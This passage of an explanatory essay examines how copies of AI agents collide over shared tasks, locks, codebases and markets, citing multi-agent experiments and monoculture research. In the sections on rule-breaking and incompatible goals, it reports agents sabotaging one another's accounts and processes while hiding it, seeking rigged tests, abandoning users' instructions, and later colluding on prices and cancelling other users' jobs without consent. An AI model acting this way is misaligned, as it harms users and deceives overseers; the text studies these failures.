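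A program should calculate the hash. When Gu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the code for a simple random-number generator and asked it to work out the result without running the code, it was right 94.3% of the time. At that error rate, copies would misassign about one task in 18. They also need to word each task identically, because "fix login bug" and "fix the login bug" have unrelated hashes and will probably go to different workers.

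The worker numbers also need a rule for using them. In Ezaki and colleagues' participation test, which had a one-third target, some GPT-6 Sol agents received the numbers 1 to 4 with no explanation. Agent 1 took part in 92% of groups, agent 2 in 2%, agent 3 in 100% and agent 4 in 34%. The numbers made the agents behave differently, but not in a way that met the target.

### Leaders and queues

A leader can divide the work with more judgement than a formula can. Agents can elect one by Raft's method, or give the role to the first agent that claims a particular lock. If the leader fails, they need to replace it without ending up with two leaders at once. Raft requires a candidate to win votes from more than half of the servers, so two candidates can't both win the same election. It also numbers its elections so servers can ignore an old leader that comes back.

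A leader that is a language model can become a bottleneck. If it takes 20 seconds to assign each job and each job takes five minutes, it can keep only about 15 agents busy. It may also assign the same job twice. Teaching slides from UT Austin on running agents in parallel advise keeping control flow, the decisions about what runs next, in ordinary code.

A central queue keeps copies apart by holding the list of tasks and giving the next one to whichever agent asks. An ordinary database can do this thousands of times a second. The queue usually attaches a lease to each task, so that another agent gets it if the first one disappears. If an agent finishes a task but crashes before reporting it, another agent will do it again, so tasks should be safe to repeat. A queue also doesn't detect when two differently worded tasks are the same, and if it fails, all the agents stop.

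Agents still shouldn't ask the queue for work 30 times a second. The queue can notify them when there is something to do. Claude Code has a similar feature, Monitor, which passes on new output from a background script. Anthropic says this avoids polling altogether.

### When agents don't follow the rule

Many locks are only advisory. The text files in Anthropic's shared folder, for example, don't stop an agent from working on a task that another has claimed. Ordinary programs respect such locks because their programmers wrote them that way, but an agent told to respect them may forget the instruction or decide that its own job matters more.

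In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down one another's processes. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The agents had no lock, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents break one. But agents willing to disable a rival's account could also delete its lock file if they had permission.

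Any important resource should therefore enforce the rule itself. A repository can reject an upload from an agent that doesn't hold the claim, and a storage system can check the fencing token. The agents also shouldn't have permission to change the lock or the queue.

### Choosing a method

When one organisation controls all the agents, assigning places usually works better than randomness, as it would have for the nine agents competing for eight server places. But random methods need no shared authority, so they still work when the competitors don't know one another. This matters most when agents are choosing strategies, because markets and public roads seldom have anyone who can assign places.

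| What copies compete for | Suitable method | What it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Random suffix | A draw by the computer and enough characters for the group | Agents do the same work under different names |
| Locks | Atomic claim with a lease and fencing token | A resource that checks the token | A slow agent loses its lease and wastes its work |
| Access to a busy server | Exponential backoff with jitter | Waits longer than the time an attempt takes | Long delays when demand stays above capacity |
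| Tasks on a shared list | Central queue | One list that every agent uses | Duplicate tasks with different wording, or a failed queue |
| Tasks, when agents can't communicate | Hashing | Numbered workers and identical task names | Uneven workloads, and tasks left with a dead worker |
| Strategies | Assigned shares, or a random choice with suitable probabilities | A coordinator, or a good estimate of capacity and the number of competitors | Crowding by chance, or by competitors who follow another rule |

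## How do copies collide in shared codebases and task lists?

Software projects use many of these methods at once. An agent picks a task, claims it, edits its own copy of the code, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the project's main version. Copies that make similar choices can interfere with one another at every step. People can too, and the most detailed accounts of agent teams don't include a matched team of different models or human programmers for comparison, so it's hard to tell which failures happened because the agents were copies. A rough test is whether the failure would still have happened if each agent had its own preferences.

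### Choosing the next task

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and could communicate with the others only through the repository. Whenever an agent finished a task, a script started a new session, which chose its next task itself. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build Linux for three types of processor.

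In Carlini's compiler project, agents claimed tasks by adding files to a shared folder. They usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. Copies will probably agree on which problem that is, so choosing this way makes collisions more likely. The claims were enough while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because an agent could take another test if its first choice was already claimed. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite.

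Progress stopped when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. This could have happened even if the agents weren't copies of one model, because if a failing build reveals one bug at a time, 16 programmers with very different tastes would also start with that bug. It's less clear why the claim files didn't help, unless the agents gave the same bug different names.

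Carlini solved the problem by giving each agent a different part of the kernel to test. GCC, an established compiler, could already build the whole kernel. A new test program used GCC to compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler to compile the rest. If the kernel worked, the files built by the agents' compiler had not triggered the bug. If it failed, the agent could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search.

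Suppose ten of the kernel's files trigger bugs, and each agent's selection contains a random 5% of all files. A selection then includes at least one bug-triggering file about 40% of the time, but two agents' selections share one only about 2.5% of the time. The project's ordinary tests similarly had a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them, using a selection that stayed the same for each agent but differed between agents. Each agent could therefore tell when it had broken something, and the group still covered all the files.

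Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had a similar problem when its agents built a web browser. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that every commit at first had to be completely correct. A single typo could halt the whole system, and many agents left their tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. Cursor relaxed the rule so that agents could leave small errors for others to fix. Lin suggests cleaning up a separate copy of the code before each release.

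### Waiting for a turn

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) described Cursor's earliest team of agents, which had no leader. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, then claimed a task and updated the file. Agents were supposed to take a lock before changing the file, but some held it too long or never released it, some crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, or of one to three in Lin's later account.

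A lock limits how much a group of agents can produce. If each agent has to hold it for 20 minutes of every hour's work, the group can never do more than three agents' work, however many agents it has. A team of 20 different models would face the same limit. Using 20 copies of one model matters here only because if one copy misunderstands locks, the other 19 do too, and Lin found that more prompting didn't correct the misunderstanding.

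Cursor then let agents read the file freely, but rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since that agent last read it. The agents spent less time waiting, but they now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress. Shared preferences could be the cause. If one copy is too cautious to take on a hard problem, the others probably are too, whereas a more varied group might include an agent willing to try. But the arrangement also discouraged large tasks, since an agent that changes a lot of code risks more conflicts with other agents.

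Other problems at Cursor seem more likely to have arisen because the agents were copies. Lin reports that a major problem tended to appear repeatedly and in many agents. Once, many agents simultaneously ran "git restore", which undoes changes to files, and delayed one another. Git and many other programming tools use their own locks, which seldom cause problems for a programmer working alone.

Cursor solved this by no longer letting workers choose their tasks. In its final design, one planner owns the whole project and can hand parts of it to subplanners, which can divide their parts further. Each worker takes a task, completes it on its own copy of the code, and reports to the planner that requested it. Workers don't communicate with one another. The system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Workers still sometimes edited the same file, but Cursor found it more efficient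 to let them resolve these conflicts than to prevent every one.

This is good evidence that a hierarchy lets hundreds of agents work on one project, but it isn't a clean test of copies of one model, because Cursor eventually used different models for different roles and changed the instructions and models along the way. The number of commits is also a poor measure of quality, and Lin acknowledges that the browser had flaws.

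### Getting changes merged

Agents that have chosen separate tasks may still write changes that don't fit together. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 by having swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each swarm used one of five Claude models and worked for 12 hours with a shared forum and repository.

In the swarms of 80 agents, those running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share of pull requests that agents merged fell as swarms grew, most steeply for these two models.

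We would expect some decline in any team. Suppose two pull requests open at the same time have a 2% chance of conflicting. A pull request will then conflict with at least one of nine others 17% of the time, and with at least one of 79 others 80% of the time. If copies favour the same files, the chance for each pair is higher and conflicts become common in smaller groups. If that chance is 5%, a pull request will conflict with at least one of nine others 37% of the time.

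Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because their agents rarely worked on one another's files. Anthropic measured this overlap as the share of code in an agent's files that other agents had written. An agent that wrote nine-tenths of every file it worked on would score 0.1. Scores were low for every model, though Sonnet 5's were relatively high. It was the only model whose agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

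Keeping to separate files is a sensible way to avoid collisions, and human teams do it too. Anthropic compares the failures in this experiment to human ones. It also tried assigning roles in the prompt and making one agent the chief executive, but neither made much difference. All the games were bad and had confusing interfaces, so a high merge rate didn't mean the agents had built something worth playing.

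Agents can still have trouble sharing a codebase when they can't choose the same task. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents different features to add to the same code. The features were compatible but usually required changes in the same places. Agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features.

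Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but didn't significantly improve their success. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of pairs had merge conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But changes can merge cleanly and still not work together. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. In 42% of 50 failures that researchers examined by hand, one agent had clearly explained its work and the other carried on as if that work wouldn't exist.

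On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. About half of the drop from two agents to four may be because larger teams have more features to get right. If each agent succeeded independently at the rate implied by the pairs, all four would succeed 47% of the time. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may work together better, but the results suggest that giving every copy a different task removes only part of the problem.

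Putting one agent in charge of merging can also cause delays. When Cursor tried this, hundreds of workers ended up waiting for that agent to approve their changes. Lin removed the role because workers could already resolve most conflicts themselves.

### Searching without assigned places

Copies with identical instructions don't always crowd together. In the security search that Anthropic reported alongside the game, 45 agents with the same prompt searched 15 open-source projects for flaws that an attacker could exploit. They could choose where to look, discuss their work on a forum and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. Anthropic compared this swarm with its usual method of having each agent work alone on an assigned section of code.

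The swarm running Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities, and the agents with assigned sections found 21. But the swarm used about 27 million tokens, while the other agents used 6.5 million, and about half of its findings were outside the core code that the other agents were confined to. Counting only the core code, Anthropic judges that the two methods found about the same number of vulnerabilities per token. A swarm running Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities.

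The two methods had only 12 findings in common, and Anthropic calls them largely complementary. But most of the benefit comes from the swarm, which found 266 vulnerabilities. The usual method, with assigned agents, found 21, and the swarm missed only nine of those.

Several things could have kept the swarm's agents from colliding. There were many flaws to find, and one agent's work didn't depend on another's. The agents also built their own tools and specialised in different types of flaw, and the forum let them see what others were doing. The forum can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that Anthropic asked to make something impressive could also talk to each other, and over half of them still chose one of two projects. To measure what the forum contributed, Anthropic would need to run the same 45 agents without it and still let them choose where to search.

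### When copies have incompatible goals

Assigning different goals prevents duplicate work, but it can also put copies in conflict. In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had up to four hours to rewrite the same program in a different language and put their version on a shared server. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Their sabotage grew more aggressive, and some disguised what they were doing.

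Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with copies of each model. In some runs, one agent locked the others out or all but one gave up. Other runs ended in a truce or never settled. Dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never settled, while most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. Mythos 5 had a truce rate of 98%, which includes some runs in which one agent first won by force and then undid its actions.

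A truce didn't give every user what they wanted. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to a contest to find which language the program performed best in. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. In many other truces, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a human to decide, which seems better when their instructions conflict.

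Contradictory instructions would cause conflict in any team, but copies of one model may also share a temperament. If the model tends to escalate, none of the three agents is likely to calm the others down. If it tends to make peace, an agent that proposes a truce has two partners who will probably agree. This could help explain why results differed so much between models. Groups of different models would test this by showing whether one peaceful agent is enough to stop two that escalate.

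### One agent for each user

Agents' goals can also compete without being incompatible. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied groups of people who share a resource. They compared giving each person a separate agent with using a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. In November 2026 they announced MAMUBench, a 74-scenario benchmark based on the work. Some scenarios involve a shared computing budget, some a clinic's calendar, and others a group order or booking.

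In the test closest to ordinary programming, which isn't part of the benchmark, four users each want their agent to fix a pull request and merge it before a release deadline, but the machines that check the code can't process all four in time. In the hardest of the three scenarios, the agents have 105 minutes and the checks take 130. The best plan merges a security fix and two other important changes, and leaves out an improvement that affects examples in the documentation.

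Across the three scenarios, teams running Opus 5 achieved 81% of the value of the best plan, while coordinators running the same model achieved 92%. With Sonnet 5, teams achieved 78% and coordinators 93%. When teams merged two pull requests, they merged the more valuable one first only 19% to 49% of the time, no better than chance. Coordinators did so at least 97% of the time.

In the hardest scenario, adding a leader without further guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38% and the Sonnet 5 team's from 55% to 44%. The scores rose to 95% and 96% when the researchers gave every agent an order of priority and had the leader drop the last pull request at the start. Opus 5 agents did just as well with the order of priority but no leader. These tests used only about five runs per scenario, but the differences are large.

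The shared computing budget led to inactivity rather than crowding. Between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a budget that couldn't cover them all, so someone had to decide which to cancel. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% (about 2.6 agents) to 10% (about 1.6). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams had different jobs and budgets, so team size may not account for the whole drop.

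Copies collide in a sense when each leaves a decision to the others, because they all make the same choice when only one needed to choose differently. But people also do less when responsibility is spread across a group. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found this pattern in agents building software and writing business proposals. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole product was safe, and more likely to deflect responsibility when they found a problem. Having agents criticise one another's work didn't reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did. Paliskara and colleagues found that a leader also helped with the computing budget. Teams with any version of a leader they tried did better than the team without one, at every team size.

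How often agents interfered with other users' jobs depended strongly on the model. With the same budget, teams of GPT or Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 teams did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 teams never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total, but the affected users were worse off. An AI judge decided what counted as consent, and the researchers didn't check its decisions against human ones.

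In the group orders and bookings, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order almost always received a message about the request, but read it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. This gap between checking and acting is a long-known problem that would affect agents running any model.

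The researchers reran failed orders with a rule that blocked an agent from paying until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then met the request in 73% of runs, compared with 46% when they retried without the rule. In the clinic, giving every agent stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Both changes require someone who controls the shared system or can instruct all the agents, and there may be no such person when people each bring their own agent.

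## What happens when many organisations rely on the same model?

When separate organisations use the same model, nobody can number the agents or assign their tasks, and an organisation may not know which model the others run. Researchers call this shared reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. The usual worry is that the organisations will all fail at once, as when a disease destroys every field. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can also leave organisations worse off when nothing unusual happens, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaced.

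### Two firms and one ranking

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. They hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same list.

One way to describe accuracy is the Mallows model, which gives each possible ranking the probability

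φ⁻ᵈ / Z,

where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, φ is the accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The higher φ is, the rarer mistakes are.

Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Each firm's own ranking has a φ of 2 and puts the best candidate first 57% of the time. The shared ranking has a φ of 2.2 and does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

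| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| This firm uses the shared ranking | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm gains by using the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore use it, and each ends up with 1.239 instead of the 1.241 it would have had if both had used their own rankings.

The firm that hires first benefits from the better ranking, because its hire is worth 1.478 on average instead of 1.429. But the firm that hires second loses more, with a hire worth 1.000 instead of 1.054. If the second firm made its own ranking, a good candidate whom the first firm underrated might be at the top of its list, but with a shared ranking it repeats the first firm's mistake.

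Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under the Mallows model, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a shared ranking that has this effect. But the harm can be very small. In the example it is about 0.2%, and it disappears if the shared ranking puts the best candidate first 61% of the time instead of 60%. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. In another example, with two firms and a different pattern of errors, the loss is about 4%. Under some patterns of error, sharing does no harm, and in one case the firm that hires second does better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

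The result applies to two firms only to the extent that their rankings match. Firms that use the same language model may still get different rankings, because they describe the job differently or because of random sampling.

### Interviewing the same people

A firm in that model loses only its first-choice applicant if another firm hires them first. Collisions do more harm when firms have to use interviews on people who may take other jobs. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) studies firms that all see the same score for each applicant, which is the applicant's probability of passing an interview. Each firm can interview a fixed number of people and makes an offer to everyone who passes. Applicants with several offers choose one at random.

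Suppose ten firms can each interview 20 of the same 1,000 applicants, whose scores are their chances of passing an interview and are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Anyone who passes one firm's interview would pass them all. If every firm interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores, they hire about 20 people in total. If the firms divide the top 200 applicants among themselves instead, they hire about 180. Baek and colleagues prove that as the number of interviews per firm shrinks, the gain from spreading out approaches a factor equal to the number of firms, which is ten here.

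The firms don't need a coordinator to achieve this, because each has its own reason to avoid applicants whom other firms are interviewing. A firm has a 50% chance of hiring an applicant who is certain to pass but has an interview elsewhere, and an 80% chance of hiring one with a score of 0.8 and no other interviews. When every firm makes the best choice for itself given what the others are doing, the total number of hires is close to the highest possible. If each firm interviews only a small share of applicants, the firms can reach this point by choosing one after another.

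But a firm has to know how many others are interviewing each applicant to choose well, and it learns this very slowly from its own records. Suppose it would hire 10% of the people it interviews from one group and 15% from another. It would have to interview 80 people from each group to have an 80% chance of identifying the better one, and 254 from each to have a 95% chance. Its competitors would also have to keep their own choices fixed in the meantime. Baek and colleagues therefore recommend that hiring platforms show firms how much competition there is for each applicant.

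The experiments with roads and servers suggest a risk in this advice. When copies could see where the crowd had been, they all moved to the same new place. Baek and colleagues' firms settle down because they adjust one at a time. If a platform updated every firm at once and the firms all used the same model to respond, they might crowd around the applicants they had overlooked.

Differences between the firms also reduce crowding. If applicants prefer some employers, the others have a reason to interview people with lower scores. In one example, 15 firms each interview 10% of applicants. When the firms are equally attractive, 55% of applicants find jobs, but when applicants prefer ten of the firms to the other five, 61% do.

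### When every job gets filled

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) makes the opposite assumption about failed searches. In its model, the market keeps adjusting until every job is filled and no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they ended up with. Each applicant has a true value, which firms can only estimate. All firms use the same estimate under monoculture, while under polyculture each firm makes its own, with independent errors.

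Firms hire better people under polyculture, where each firm makes its own estimate of every applicant. The firms all end up with the same pass mark, and an applicant gets a job if at least one firm's estimate is above it, so the outcome depends on each applicant's highest estimate. Suppose Alice is worth 0.2 more than Bob, and each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. If one firm estimates both, it rates Bob higher 32% of the time. If ten firms do, Bob's highest estimate is above Alice's only about 5% of the time. A shared estimate would rate Bob higher 32% of the time, however many firms used it.

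Applicants, on the other hand, benefit from monoculture on average. An estimate good enough for one firm is good enough for all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. The number of jobs doesn't change, so the same number of people go without one. But a very able applicant who would almost certainly get a job under polyculture can be rejected by every firm if the shared estimate is too low.

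Monoculture also removes the advantage of sending many applications. Under polyculture, each application gives the applicant another chance at a lucky estimate, which favours people who can afford to apply widely. Peng and Garg note that among US students who used the Common App, a shared college application system, those who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

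Both hiring papers assume that firms see identical scores, but Baek and colleagues find a large loss of hires while Peng and Garg find none. The results differ because Baek and colleagues give firms only one round of interviews, whereas Peng and Garg let the market continue after a collision until every job is filled. Baek and colleagues expect real hiring to fall somewhere between the two. Similarly, in the earlier server experiments, crowding did no harm when agents had time for another round.

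### The case against worrying

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture is less of a problem than many scholars think. Raghavan also helped develop the model in which two firms use one ranking.

According to Hedden and Raghavan, the most prominent objection to monoculture is that it shuts some people out completely, because an algorithm that rejects them at one firm will reject them everywhere. They reply that rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by the next, because if the first firm hires the top candidate, the runner-up becomes first on the shared list. They add that with 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be without a job under any system.

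Monoculture could still make it more likely that those ten all belong to one social group, depending on the algorithms. If every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, polyculture is safer, because 90 different algorithms would probably not all rank the same group at the bottom. If none has such a bias, monoculture is safer, because under polyculture candidates can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. For example, someone whom all 90 algorithms rank second will get no job if each firm has a different first choice.

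Monoculture also may not leave out the same people every year. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. One firm ranks them A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so they hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, B misses out again. If the firms shared a ranking, the person left out would change whenever the bottom-ranked candidate changed.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously, but give reasons why it may be small. First, independent judgements are rarely as independent as they are in the models, because human recruiters share prejudices and algorithms learn from overlapping data. Second, a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm misses. They cite a 2025 result by Kleinberg and colleagues that firms free to choose between shared and independent rankings achieve at least half the best possible total. *Price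 of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a bound for another hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

The third reason is that one algorithm can combine the judgements of many. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 candidates, in which firms used independent estimates, one ordinary shared estimate, or a shared average of all the independent estimates. Firms made the best hires with the shared average, slightly worse ones with independent estimates, and the worst with the ordinary shared estimate. They acknowledge that the average could be expensive to build, since someone still has to produce every independent estimate.

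These are good answers to the problem in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, but an average doesn't relieve congestion because it still produces one list. Ten firms with 20 interviews each would still interview the same 20 people, now with more reason to trust the scores. The simulations don't show this congestion because firms either hire one at a time or follow a procedure that matches them with applicants. Hedden and Raghavan mention in a footnote that firms may herd around the same candidates and fail to hire.

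Their strongest objection is that a shared algorithm can leave good options untried. Suppose people repeatedly choose whichever of two products has the better average rating so far. If the better product gets a few poor ratings early on, everyone may abandon it, and then no new ratings can correct the mistake. In simulations of 1,000 choices, several groups with separate records were collectively more likely to identify the better product than one group with a shared record, and they failed less often as the number of groups increased. A shared algorithm could be designed to try uncertain options, but users who want the best restaurant tonight have little reason to accept a worse one for the benefit of later customers.

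### Traders that share a model

The hiring models are mathematical and contain no language models. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) put language models into a simulated financial market and also asked whether more capable models behave more alike.

Ross and colleagues had seven models each decide what to trade in 64 situations, which varied in how far the price was from the asset's true value, whether it had been rising or falling, how much it fluctuated, and what analysts were saying. They removed the part of each model's response that depended on the gap between price and value, then measured how closely the remainders matched for all 21 pairs of models. The remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs of more capable models. A pair's average score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, together with whether the two models shared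 a developer, accounted for 58% of the variation between pairs. Sharing a developer made no significant difference by itself.

This finding concerns different models, not copies of one model. Because of the correlation, averaging the decisions of any number of models could at most about halve the variance of the remainders compared with a single model. The sample is small, and the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent comparisons would. Less capable models may also respond more erratically, which would lower their correlations even if their reasoning were similar.

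The market simulation did use copies. In each run, copies of one model traded a single asset alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The price rose when traders bought more than they sold. The copies could see an estimate of the true value.

The price stayed closer to the asset's true value when more of the traders were copies of the same model. When all the traders were copies, the price was off by an average of 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded the most cautiously. Agreement among the copies was useful because buying an underpriced asset raises its price towards the true value. Random traders are an easy standard to beat, though, since they have no information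 about the asset's value.

Ross and colleagues then gave every trader eight comments in every round, all claiming that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were copies of one model, the price was off by five to seven times as much as in a market of random traders. With mixed, generic comments, all of the
orders from Sonnet, Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash had moved the price in the right direction. When every comment called the estimate too high, the share fell to 42% for Sonnet, 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

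The contrast shows that the same agreement can stabilise or destabilise a market, depending on whether the traders' shared belief is true. It is much weaker evidence that sharing a model caused the damage. The comments told the traders to use a lower estimate, and any group that trusted the same false report would have made the same mistake. Separating the model's effect from the report's would have required giving different reports to copies of one model, or the same report to a mixture of models. The market runs also don't test the claim in the paper's title, since the data on capability and correlation came from the separate questionnaire.

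### How much agreement is too much?

Ross and colleagues measured the correlation between models after removing each model's response to the gap between price and value. But the situations also differed in price trends and analysts' views, so two models that reacted sensibly to the same trend would appear correlated even if they shared no unusual habits.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much such choices matter when researchers compare models' answers to test questions. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so their results would match on 68%. Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model independently gets 60% of the rest right. They still score 80% each, but their results match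 on 76% of questions, and the extra eight percentage points come entirely from differences in the questions' difficulty.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 72 models to 14,042 questions, and of 451 mostly open models to another 11,994. When they allowed for differences in question difficulty, the apparent excess agreement between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

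That doesn't prove that the models were independent, because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the analysis can miss how similar the models are. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement. It appeared when they added other companies' models, which correctly answered some of the questions that OpenAI's models had missed.

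Choosing the right baseline matters for explaining why models agree and for judging whether replacing one would help, but it matters less for counting collisions. Ten firms that interview the same 20 people waste most of their interviews, whether the algorithm favours those people for idiosyncratic reasons or they really are the best candidates. Jo and colleagues compare different models, so their results also don't cast doubt on how often copies of one model give the same answer to the same question.

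### Sellers that match prices

Relying on the same model can also help organisations at their customers' expense. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods in a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete on price. All the agents had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. If customers buy from the cheapest seller, each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to cost.

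When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic presents this as an example of similar behaviour eliminating competition. But public prices make matching easy for any seller, and Anthropic reports no comparison with people or a mixture of models. It is therefore unclear how much of the collusion came from the agents' similarity.

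### Bug reports from strangers

Outside the laboratory, the clearest sign of separate users colliding comes from open-source software maintainers. In *Linux 7.1-rc4*, Torvalds (2026) blamed shared tools for duplicate security reports. These reports fit the pattern well, because the reporters work independently and compete for the same few maintainers' attention.

Some duplicates could occur by chance. Suppose ten reports arrive in a day, the top of the range that Willy Tarreau gave, and each reporter has found one of 500 undiscovered bugs at random. The ten reports form 45 pairs, each with a one-in-500 chance of matching, so two reports of the same bug would arrive on the same day about once every 11 days. Duplicates actually came daily, often with both reports on the same day. The pool can't have been much smaller than 500, since the team had by then received several hundred reports in three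 months, most of them correct.

The tools therefore probably lead people to some bugs much more often than others. The release of a new model or the addition of new code to the kernel could also help explain the timing, by prompting many people to search the same place at once.

The duplicate reports are direct evidence of collisions between users of similar systems, but only suggestive evidence about copies of one model, because the reporters may not have been using identical weights.

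A project can be overloaded without receiving duplicate reports. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that security reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The project was receiving more than one a day, and their quality was higher than ever. These figures show contention for the maintainers' time but not duplication, since 30 people reporting 30 different bugs would also create a lot of work for a small team.

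Linux responded by changing who can see the reports. The kernel's security list is private, which protects users while the maintainers prepare a fix but also prevents reporters from seeing that somebody else has already reported the same bug. Some duplicates therefore arrived long after the first report, for a bug that Torvalds said "was already fixed a week/month ago" (quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*).

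In early May, Tarreau proposed clearer rules about which bugs belonged on the private list. In the mailing-list discussion that followed (*Documentation*, 2026), one participant wanted to go further and make every security bug found by AI public. Tarreau then drafted the new rule, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, approved it (greg k-h, 2026). The draft groups AI tools with widely available scanners, whose results anyone can reproduce. Keeping a bug found with these tools secret offers little protection, because an attacker with the same tool may already have found it. Under the draft, reporters should still withhold the code that triggers the bug and say only that they have it.

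A public report works like a claim on a shared task list, because it shows the next person that the bug is taken. It can prevent duplicate reports a week or a month later, but not when two people find the same bug on the same morning.

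## Do different models, prompts or starting points prevent collisions?

The usual advice against monoculture is to diversify, either by running several models or by giving copies of one model different prompts. This prevents a collision only if the agents end up choosing different things. If one model picks the options with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and another picks them with probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃, the chance that they match is

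p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + …

In the earlier example of three branch names (60%, 30% and 10%), two copies match 46% of the time. Replacing one copy with a model whose probabilities are 50%, 10% and 40% lowers the rate only to 37%, because both models are still most likely to pick the first name. If the replacement is instead most likely to pick the third name (10%, 30% and 60%), the rate falls to 21%.

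### How alike are different models?

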